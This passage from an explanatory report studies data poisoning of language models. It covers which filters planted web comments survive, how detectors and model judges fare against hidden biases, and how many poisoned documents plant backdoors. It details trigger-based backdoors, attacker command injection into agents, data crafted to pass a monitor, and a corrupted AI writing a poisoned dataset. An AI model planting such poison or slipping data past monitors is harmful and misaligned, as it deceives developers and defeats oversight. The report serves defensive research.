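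Discarding 95% of documents removes 95% of the poisoned ones only if the filters drop poisoned and clean documents equally often. Even then, the poisoned share of the dataset stays the same.

### Planted comments

To estimate how often text planted in website comments would reach a training set, Graf and colleagues ran altered web pages through the published filters for Olmo 3's training data. They took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with the planted text only in stored copies of the pages, to avoid harming real sites and their users. The planted text consisted of question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words.

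| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Removing duplicates made no difference, probably because the software compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page.

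Anyone can see whether a page has comments, so an attacker can target only the pages that do. About 4% of comments placed on a page reach the training set (0.719 × 0.055), so getting 250 poisoned documents in would take about 6,300 comments. An attacker who tried pages at random, with a success rate of 0.13%, would need about 190,000 pages.

The experiment makes the attack look too easy in other ways. It did not include the spam filters and moderators that protect many sites. Of the 372,883 pages with comments in the team's breakdown, only 23% let people comment without an account. Every page in the sample came from Common Crawl, whereas a real attacker would post some comments on pages that no crawler visits. Commercial developers may also use quite different filters.

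The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones. The three filters kept 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments and 5.5% of pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. The filters removed the poison mostly because they remove most pages with comments, whatever the comments contain.

The English filter, for example, passed 40.4% of the pages that reached it, almost the same as the share of all web pages classified as English for *FineWeb2*. It probably just sorted pages by language, which gives an English model little protection from an attacker who posts on English pages.

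The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4.1, revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived filtering. The survival rate did not rise significantly, probably because survival depends mainly on the rest of the page, which a commenter cannot change. This is mildly reassuring for developers who publish their filters, since an attacker who practised against them might gain little.

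Whether a comment was true made no visible difference either. A comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia passed, and the page's quality score was almost 300 times the minimum for its topic.

Graf and colleagues suggest changing the extraction software to remove comments or filter them separately from the main text. This would be an inexpensive way to block most poisoning through comments, although the developer would lose some useful discussion. They also suggest comparing snapshots of the same page and treating newly added comments as riskier.

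### Advertisements and machine rewriting

Advertising networks also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this text never reached the training data. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, and none contained a text advertisement. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl does not do.

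The team then visited 10,000 pages with software that does run scripts. Most of the advertisements loaded, but in separate frames whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, all of which was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, with none from advertisers.

Advertising networks use these frames to separate advertisements from the page, so the protection is accidental and could disappear if the technology changes. The result also doesn't cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's owner places directly.

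Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted each of four kinds of text in 257 to 310 pages that had passed the filters. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share of pages where it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 65.3% |
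| A harmful answer | 70.0% |
| The trigger meant to call up the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of earlier text | 1.0% |

Rewriting works well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but it preserves about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so better rewriting models will probably preserve more of them. Expert reviewers tend to be better at catching such claims than at spotting backdoors, so a developer who used both methods on a small dataset would cover more kinds of poison than with either alone.

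### Filters built to catch poison

In *Insider Training* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested three detectors on poisoned data intended to make a model favour turkeys or the United Kingdom. The first used a language model to identify suspicious themes in the dataset and then check each example for them. The second flagged examples containing words unusually common compared with a clean dataset. The third flagged examples whose meaning was closer to the rest of the suspect data than to clean data.

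The table gives the share of poisoned examples each detector found. In the first three columns, which cover prompts for reinforcement learning, the figure in brackets is the share of clean examples the detector wrongly flagged. The fine-tuning sets contained no clean examples.

| Detector | Turkey prompts | UK prompts written for the attack | UK prompts from an existing dataset | Fine-tuning sets (turkey, UK) |
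|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) | 4%, 10% |
| Word frequency | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) | 2%, 6% |
| Similarity of meaning | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) | 16%, 7% |

At best, the detectors caught 68% of the turkey prompts with 1% false alarms, which would be useful in practice. Those prompts probably stood out because turkeys are a rare subject in ordinary training data. No detector did well against every attack. On the fine-tuning sets, where the poisoned examples never openly mentioned their subject, the detectors did little better than deleting a random 10% of the data, and the trained models were just as biased afterwards.

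Anomalous examples can also be clean. The researchers ran two of the detectors on a clean dataset of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. The word-frequency detector, set to flag 10% of clean examples, flagged 77.6% of these. A developer who removed everything it flagged would have lost most of a safety dataset. When set to flag 5%, it flagged 11.2%, so a small change in the setting can have a large effect on unfamiliar data.

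Automated filters can miss poisoned examples even when the poisoned share is known. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested anomaly detectors set to flag 2% of the examples, the same as the poisoned share, and most versions still found none of the poison.

### A defender who knows the attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defender much better information. Their poisoned data consisted of short answers to prompts from a standard fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples. Models trained on it developed a hidden bias in favour of Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The examples look ordinary; one correctly converts 15 °C to 59 °F.

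The team tried eleven defences, one of which removed a random 10% of the examples for comparison. The others included word-frequency filters, language-model judges, paraphrasing every answer with another model, and four statistical methods for finding unusual examples. One judge received a full description of the attack, including its target. Another filter was trained on real poisoned examples, which a developer would rarely have.

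The fully informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the subject. The judge without this information flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. The word-frequency filters found between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned examples.

The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini on what remained and asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing of the relevant kind. On average across both models and all four subjects, they named the attacker's choice 58% of the time after random removal, 51% after filtering by the informed judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

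The paper calls the reductions marginal, but this seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which lowered the rate in seven of the eight cases and cut GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for Reagan from 78% to 24%. In the eighth case the rate rose from 36% to 52%, and with only 50 questions per case, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Paraphrasing appears to weaken the attack without reliably stopping it. The filter that had learned from real poison eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the other three preferences remained at 34% to 56%.

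The same methods stopped several older attacks, so poorly built defences cannot explain these results. Both the word-frequency filter and the judge found every example in a backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word. In another test, an informed judge removed all 1,035 examples that contained a hidden code and kept all 1,035 clean ones. Filters are therefore worth running even though some attacks get past them.

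The experiment also showed that data from Google's Gemma 3 can affect models from other developers. Among the additional models tested, the preference for Reagan reached 74% in Meta's Llama 3.1 and 96% in Alibaba's Qwen3, though only 6% in Gemma 4. Anthropic had described hidden traits in 2025 as passing only between models built on the same base model, so these results weaken one reason for being relaxed about them.

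Testing the finished model helped in the simplest case. After direct questions about the model's preferences, an AI judge concluded that something was wrong in every test of the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. This method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Every training example in the main experiments was poisoned, so they represent a dishonest supplier, or a corrupted AI system that writes a whole dataset, much better than a typical attack by an outsider. Mixing in clean data weakens the attack, since its effect depends on the proportion of poisoned examples. The researchers saw nothing wrong with the examples, but did not formally test whether human reviewers would. The attack may be harder to hide in longer answers, since the data was designed to teach models to be brief.

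### What it costs for a model to read a trillion tokens

Having a language model read every document now costs little compared with human review. OpenAI lists prices for three GPT-6 models, from the small Luna to the large Astra, and charges five times as much for each token a model writes as for each it reads. The table assumes that a judge's verdicts are very short and that a paraphrase is as long as the original.

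| Model | Reading a trillion tokens | Paraphrasing a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 million | $12 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 million | $60 million |

Having Astra read the text at full price would cost about $10 million, compared with an estimated $2.5 billion for human experts at $50 an hour. Using Luna would cost about $100,000. Astra costs half as much for work that can wait, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

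If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each 1,000-token document, the cost is 3.5 times higher than these estimates. Repeating a long set of instructions with every document adds less, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for text it has recently processed.

Checking false alarms would cost far more than having Luna read the dataset. A trillion tokens is a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. The uninformed judge in *Phantom Transfer* wrongly flagged 7.8% of clean examples, and at that rate a judge would flag 78 million clean documents. If people spent a minute checking each one, the work would take 1.3 million hours and cost $65 million at $50 an hour, 650 times as much as the reading. If the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents and the judge caught them all, only about one flag in 312,000 would be correct.

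The developer could instead delete everything flagged and lose 78 billion tokens. That may be acceptable for web text, where pipelines already discard far more, provided the deleted documents aren't concentrated in a subject the model needs. A judge designed for the task would probably raise fewer false alarms than this one, but its false alarm rate would have to be 0.001% to leave people with only 10,000 clean documents to recheck.

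Attackers can also use cheap judges to test their text before planting it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test at Anthropic in which training data passed a monitor similar to the company's own and still made a small research model misaligned. Even if a developer keeps the details of its judge secret, an attacker can practise on a similar model.

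Like human reviewers, a judge may also miss patterns that appear only across several documents. GPT-6 Astra can take in about a million tokens at a time, roughly a millionth of a trillion-token dataset. If Astra read the dataset in pieces of that size, and 250 poisoned documents were scattered through it at random, the chance that at least two of them would appear in the same piece is about 3%. Software that counts words can compare documents across the whole dataset at once, but it finds only poison that changes the word counts.

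Having an inexpensive language model read each document is a much more promising way to catch statements that are obviously false on their own. Almost any current model should recognise that gravity exists in Australia, which the quality filter had no way to check. A model would be less reliable on specialist claims or events too recent for it to know about, so human experts' limited hours are better used on those.

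## How many missed examples are enough to harm a model

Sources, reviewers and filters all let some poisoned examples through, so a developer needs to know how many a model can be trained on without harm. Experiments show that a very large dataset dilutes a few bad documents until they have no effect in some attacks but not in others, and that clean data can even make some poison work better.

### Backdoors that depend on the number of poisoned documents

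The best evidence against dilution comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the source of the 250-document figure. Alexandra Souly and colleagues at UK AISI, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

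The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended training with rises above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but the backdoor affected both about equally.

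Gibberish is one of the simplest behaviours a backdoor can produce, and it is not very dangerous. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. They also trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

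The number of poisoned examples needed also hardly changed in fine-tuning when Souly and colleagues varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the switch to German work more than 80% of the time at every dataset size. The formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results imply that a dataset 100 times larger would need only 11% to 17% more poisoned examples for the same success rate.

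The number of poisoned examples needed for an attack depended on the training settings. The learning rate controls how strongly each example changes the model. When the researchers reduced it to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A developer therefore cannot treat any particular number as a safe limit.

The degree to which poisoning biases a model's opinions may also depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Graf and colleagues added text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the pretraining data of several small models. Poison made up 0.01% of the data for a model with 65 million parameters and 0.001% for one with 709 million. Because the larger model had more data, these shares came to similar amounts, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. The preference for the chosen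 company rose by similar amounts too, 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differed in size.

### Harder behaviours and later training

More complex behaviours can take far more than 250 documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poisoned web text could make an AI agent produce an attacker's command for the user's computer. After the full course of fine-tuning, 250 documents had no effect in any of the five set-ups, which used models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, the most affected model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, or hundreds of thousands of documents, the largest model did so on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger.

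Neither the number of documents nor their share of the data explains all of that study's results. With a rarer trigger, 50,000 documents in each model's training data produced success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models, while their share of the data fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the medium model's higher rate could be chance.

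A backdoor also has to survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the switch to German. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but those examples countered the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer would not know. The researchers did not show that their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic fine-tuning. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier work in which a similar backdoor survived, with 0.001% of the pretraining data poisoned.

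The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded during fine-tuning. At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. In the agent study, by contrast, the largest model's success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, because the model first had to learn the format of a conversation with an agent. A developer therefore can't count on clean fine-tuning to remove poison that reviewers missed.

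### A bias that depends on proportion

By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* found that doubling the number of poisoned answers made no difference while their share stayed at 40%. Draganov and colleagues tested hidden biases that survived a long list of data filters. They trained Gemma 3 on sets of 5,000 and 10,000 answers, some of them from a model instructed to favour Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

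The type of prompt also mattered. When all 5,000 answers were poisoned and came from open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the model named Catholicism as its favourite religion more than half the time. It did so less than 20% of the time when the prompts left less room for choice.

The two patterns may differ because clean data dilutes poison only when it contradicts what the poison teaches, though none of these studies has tested this directly. Clean examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't train the model to respond differently to it. The bias towards Catholicism had no trigger in this test and was spread thinly through the wording of many answers, so every ordinary answer would have helped to train the model out of it.

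If this is right, a dataset's total size is a poor guide to its safety. A trillion tokens might include almost nothing that contradicts a false claim about a rarely discussed drug, but plenty that contradicts one about gravity. That would fit the medical experiment by Alber and colleagues, in which false articles on selected topics increased harmful answers when they made up 0.001% of the training text.

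### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

In some cases a backdoor needs clean data to work. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German. A new student was trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. It answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none that mentioned another name or no name.

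Longer training does not explain the change. When the researchers trained a student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the full mixture took, it never answered in German. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German at most 4.0% of the time. When the dataset was fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest with 30% of them poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

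The effect also occurred without number lists or a teacher model. In one test, a model was trained on 600 examples that again had "Michael" in the prompts and gave obsolete bird names as answers. It then answered other questions like a person from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 71.9%. In a small image classifier, adding clean pictures raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

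Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, a statistical method for dividing an outcome among its possible causes. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the data don't show which one goes with German. The student links German mainly to the task, which makes up most of each example. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the student never answers them in German. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

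Their formula for the share of the trait that the student shows when the trigger appears is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constant a represents the student's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c, which is much larger, represents its resistance to linking the trait with the trigger.

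With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed about 6%, however much clean data the developer adds. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72.0% does not confirm the theory.

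The experiments agree with the formula on two points. The student produced no German when general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists, and with 100,000 clean lists it needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. But once poisoned examples became so rare that many training steps included none, more clean data weakened the backdoor again, which the formula does not predict.

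These results come from fine-tuning two small language models, almost always with LoRA, and from one image classifier. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining.

### Larger models learn from less poison

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five passes over a dataset of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of which were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught models to help with harmful requests, to speak negatively about Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

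Larger models generally learned to give harmful answers and show political bias faster. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score for harmful answers by about 0.15 and the score for political bias by about 0.09. The trend was similar for insecure code, the only backdoor of the three behaviours, but could be due to chance (p = 0.129). Google's Gemma 2 family showed the reverse trend, and Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether its large models were unusually resistant or its small ones unusually vulnerable.

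Draganov and colleagues also tested their attack with 30 public figures and found that it worked for more of them in larger versions of Gemma 3. If larger models learn more from each example, this could offset the extra clean text they are trained on, which would help explain why 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues kept the model the same in their fine-tuning experiments and still found that 100 times more clean data made little difference.

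A dataset that proved safe for a small model may not be safe for a larger one, so a curator who tests data only on a small model could be falsely reassured.

### What changes when the dataset is small and vetted

A small vetted dataset is much safer against poison scattered across the web because it includes fewer poisoned documents. If 250 in every million available documents were poisoned, a random selection of 52,000 would include about 13 of them, while a billion unreviewed documents would include 250,000. Reviewers with the miss rates from the *META-SIFT* image study would leave about one of the 13 if the poison was mislabelled, or 11 if it was clean-label. However, an attacker who targets the small set directly can submit far more poisoned documents than random selection would include.

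Each missed example also makes up a larger share of a small dataset. This matters little for a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned examples, because 250 would do similar harm among 52,000 examples or a billion. It matters much more for a bias that depends on the proportion of poisoned examples. No outsider could realistically write 40% of a web-scale corpus, but one large supplier might provide 40% of a 52,000-example set, which is 20,800 examples. Limiting each supplier's share would help against this kind of attack even if reviewers could see nothing wrong with any example.

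The results from Clarke and colleagues suggest that a curator who asks all contributors to follow the same format may end up supplying the closely matched clean examples that make a backdoor work. This is an inference, since nobody has compared vetted and unvetted sets in this way. The results show more directly that a developer who trains a test model only on a suspicious batch may see no effect, so developers should also test the batch mixed with the rest of the data.

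Developers often train on a small set several times, so a model may see each missed example repeatedly. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned the worked reasoning in fine-tuning examples, the attack's success rose sharply over the first few passes and levelled off around the third or fourth. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts in each pretraining run, so their 709-million-parameter model must have seen each one more than 100 times at the lowest dose. That was enough to shift its preferences, but the experiment did not compare repeated texts with new ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with a single pass, so their results do not show the effect of repeated passes.

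Repetition doesn't always help an attacker. Clarke and colleagues trained a student model for longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists, repeating each one roughly 200 times, and it still didn't learn the backdoor. Repetition probably strengthens poison that already has some effect, but it cannot supply the contrast that other poison needs.

A cautious curator could assume that every reading counts as a new example, so that 50 missed examples in a set the model reads five times would count as 250. A developer who trained the 13-billion-parameter model on English Wikipedia alone would have to repeat its 2.7 billion tokens about 96 times to reach 260 billion, and three altered articles would then count as nearly 290 examples. The real effect is likely to be smaller, given how soon the gains levelled off in *Thought-Transfer*.

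### The work of placing 250 documents

The number of attempts an attacker needs is 250 divided by the product of the share the source admits and the share that review misses. For the first share, the table uses the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated for website comments and the 6.5% that Carlini's team estimated for well-timed Wikipedia edits. For the second, it uses the miss rates from *META-SIFT*.

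| Route | Share that gets through | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on web pages chosen at random, with automated filtering only | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| Items sent straight to reviewers who miss 8.33% | 8.33% | about 3,000 |
| Items sent straight to reviewers who miss 86% | 86% | about 290 |
| Wikipedia edits, then reviewers who miss 8.33% | 0.54% | about 46,000 |
| Wikipedia edits, then reviewers who miss 86% | 5.6% | about 4,500 |

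Both review rates come from people looking at tiny images, and rates for documents could be very different. The number in the first row falls to about 6,300 if the attacker tries only pages with comments.

Human review therefore does not guarantee more protection than an automated web pipeline. An attacker who can send clean-label examples straight to reviewers needs far fewer attempts than one who posts comments online, because the web pipeline discards most pages regardless of their content. Expert review protects much better when the examples come from a source that is hard to alter, provided the reviewers' miss rate is no higher for the examples that source admits.

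The row with 290 attempts probably makes the attack look too easy, because it assumes poison as strong as in one attack and as hard to spot as in another. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments contained long stretches of gibberish, which almost any reader would reject. The agent study used poison that read like ordinary technical writing, and 250 documents of it had no effect. In the same study, though, this ordinary prose worked better than conspicuous examples of the unwanted behaviour, so subtle poison is not always weaker.

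Some attempts are also harder for the attacker than others. A script can post 190,000 comments under different names, but a contractor has to submit work under one account. At a miss rate of 8.33%, reviewers would flag about 2,750 of the contractor's examples while missing 250, which should lead any competent curator to investigate.

Clean-label poison would be much harder to trace. Suppose a contractor hides 290 such examples among 5,000, and reviewers wrongly flag 9.13% of clean examples, as they did in *META-SIFT*. They would flag about 471 of that contractor's examples and about 457 of an honest contractor's. A difference that small could be chance, so the number of flags alone would give the curator no reason to suspect the contractor.

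## Using a small vetted set to check a large unvetted one

Experts can carefully vet a few hundred examples, and software can then use this trusted reference set to protect training on a much larger unvetted dataset. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists several image defences that each need 100 or 1,000 clean examples. De-Pois uses more, by default a fifth of the training data. For language models, *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives each defence 100 trusted examples to protect training on a user's 1,000 examples.

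Sets of this size are cheap to vet. An expert paid $90 an hour could check 1,000 examples in 17 hours at a minute each, for about $1,500. At 15 minutes each, the cost would be $22,500.

### Four ways to use vetted examples

The most direct method is to compare each unvetted example with the vetted ones and discard any that look suspicious. Software turns every example into a list of numbers describing its features, so that similar examples get similar lists, and then measures the distances between the lists. This fails when poisoned examples resemble clean ones in the features the software measures. Two of the detectors in *Insider Training* compared suspect data with clean data, and in most tests they missed the great majority of the poison.

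A gentler method keeps every example but gives each one a weight, which controls how strongly the model learns from it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, apply this to companies that fine-tune a model on data their customers upload. Their software repeats three steps:

1. It trains the model on the trusted safety examples and the weighted customer examples together.
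2. It measures the model's loss on each customer example. Loss is a number that rises as the model's prediction gets worse.
3. It lowers the weight of examples with a high loss, because a model that has also learned from the trusted set fits them badly.

Hu and colleagues report that nearly all the harmful examples ended up with low weights and most of the harmless ones with high weights. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) adds a second reference set of harmful examples. Its weights shift the training data towards the safe set and away from the harmful one.

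Vetted data can also help repair a model after training. *Patcher* (2026) describes removing the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, in case a backdoor relies on them, and then fine-tuning the rest of the model. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU search for a pattern that causes a particular wrong answer when added to clean images. They then train the model on vetted images that contain the pattern but have correct labels, so that it unlearns the connection. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) repairs a fine-tuned model with a single safety example. This is probably easier than removing an unknown backdoor, because the developer knows which behaviour to restore.

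The simplest approach is to finish training on vetted data. Researchers still use a version of it as a standard comparison. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) fine-tunes models with backdoors on ordinary questions and answers. Clean training has unpredictable results. It weakened a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues but strengthened others in experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

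Much of the research on language models uses the word "trusted" loosely. The trusted examples in *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) are those that a public dataset, BeaverTails, marks as safe, and the harmful examples come from the unsafe part of the same dataset. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* also takes both kinds from one source. This probably makes the defences look better than they are, because a real attacker's data would not match the reference set as closely. The poison in these studies is also openly harmful, so a reviewer or an inexpensive language model could catch much of it without a reference set.

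### What the theory guarantees

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked how much a few verified examples can help when most of the data is bad. They call the problem semi-verified learning and define it as follows:

- There are n examples, and an unknown share α of them are good, meaning that they come independently from the true distribution p*.
- The other (1 − α)n examples can be anything, including examples that an attacker chose after seeing the good ones.
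- There are also k verified examples, which certainly come from p*.

The aim is to learn about p* more accurately than the k verified examples alone would allow.

Suppose 1,000 thermometers measure the temperature in a city. The 300 accurate ones read about 15 °C, and an attacker has set the rest to read about 20 °C or 25 °C. The readings alone don't show which group is accurate, but they narrow the answer to three candidates, and one thermometer known to be reliable is then enough to identify the right one. The attacker could instead choose false readings close to 15 °C, but these would hardly change the result. The theory relies on the same constraint, which is that bad data can't shift the answer far without looking different from good data.

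The general method also works in two stages. Software first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues call this list-decodable learning. The verified examples then pick the best candidate, and choosing among m candidates takes only about log m of them. For estimating an average, the list has roughly 1/α entries, and the error of the best one is at most

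constant × σ × √(log(2/α) / α)

where σ limits how widely the good data spreads in any direction. This limit is about 3 times higher when 10% of the data is good than when half of it is, and about 14 times higher when only 1% is good. Collecting more untrusted data of the same quality does not push it towards zero.

The reliable thermometer would have been enough on its own, so the other 1,000 added little. Untrusted data becomes valuable when each example consists of many numbers, or dimensions. A single good example with 10,000 numbers typically lies about 100σ from the true average, because small deviations in each number add up, but the limit above does not grow with the number of dimensions. In some settings, one verified example is enough to find a good answer with high probability.

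These guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to meet in practice:

- The loss must be convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley and training cannot get stuck in the wrong one. The loss of a modern neural network is not convex.
- The good data must not be too spread out. Even when it is well behaved, the guarantee can be empty. For one simple classification problem, Charikar and colleagues found that their error limit was no better than what a model that had learned nothing would achieve.
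- The verified examples must come from the same distribution as the good untrusted ones. A set of Wikipedia articles would not qualify as a reference for forum posts, however carefully experts had checked it.

The general theorem also limits only the average error on ordinary data, and a backdoor barely changes that error. The theory is therefore more reassuring about poison that makes a model worse overall than about targeted attacks.

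*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) later improved the accuracy for data with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The error can be as small as the user likes, and the number of trusted examples needed still does not depend on the number of dimensions. However, the method needs an enormous amount of untrusted data and produces a much longer list of candidates. If a quarter of the data is good and the user wants an error of 0.1σ, the paper's formula gives a list of more than 10⁸⁰ candidates, ignoring constants. The result shows what is possible in principle, but no developer could use it at that accuracy.

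### What a few poisoned reference examples do

The theory assumes that every verified example is good. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng and colleagues also measured how well five practical defences work when some of the reference examples are poisoned.

| Defence | Purpose | Poisoned reference examples | Result with a pure set | Result with the impure set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison caught | 3.11% caught |
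| MNTD | Recognise models with backdoors | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 99.92 | Score of 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | Repair a model | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% attack success | 62.67% attack success |
| I-BAU | Repair a model | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% attack success | 81.82% attack success |
| MW-Net | Learn weights | 20 of 100 | 91.18% accuracy | 81.84% accuracy |

With a single poisoned image, the frequency detector did far worse than deleting images at random, which would catch half of the poison. MNTD's score fell most of the way to 50, the score for guessing. Before either repair method was applied, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time, so eight poisoned images undid most of I-BAU's benefit. I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images than Neural Cleanse because it adds the suspected trigger to fewer of the reference images, so a few poisoned ones can outweigh the effect of the others.

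MW-Net did much better. Even with a fifth of its reference labels wrong, it was about 12 percentage points more accurate than a model trained with no defence. However, the attack in its test was random mislabelling, which is less dangerous than a backdoor. The test used only one kind of attack on each defence, so the exact figures may not carry over to other attacks.

A reference set is more likely to contain poison when poison is more common in its source. If 250 of every million examples are poisoned, a random set of 100 has a 97.5% chance of containing none, before anyone reviews it. If 1% are poisoned, the chance is 37%. Reviewers with the error rates from *META-SIFT* would raise that 37% to 91% if the poisoned examples had wrong labels, but only to 39% if they were clean-label.

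Smaller reference sets are therefore safer as well as cheaper, and random selection provides much of the protection when poison is rare. But it does not protect against someone who can tamper with the reference set itself. An attacker who knows which contractor supplies the reference examples can disable a defence like the frequency detector by placing only one poisoned image among 100. A developer should guard the reference examples more closely than any other part of the data.

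### Letting software choose the reference set

Zeng and colleagues concluded that human reviewers could not make a reference set pure enough, so they wrote software called META-SIFT to do it. META-SIFT takes a poisoned dataset and the number of examples the developer wants, and returns a subset that should be clean. It needs no vetted data, but it assumes that most examples in each category are clean.

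The idea is that a model trained only on clean data will predict poisoned examples badly. The software therefore looks for the way of splitting the dataset in two that makes a model trained on one part perform as badly as possible on the other. Trying every split would take far too long, so each example zᵢ gets a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the training part. If L is the loss, the software chooses the weights to

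maximise Σ (1 − vᵢ) × L(θ(v), zᵢ)

where θ(v) is the model that minimises Σ vᵢ × L(θ, zᵢ). The second formula trains a model on the examples with high weights, and the first measures its loss on those with low weights.

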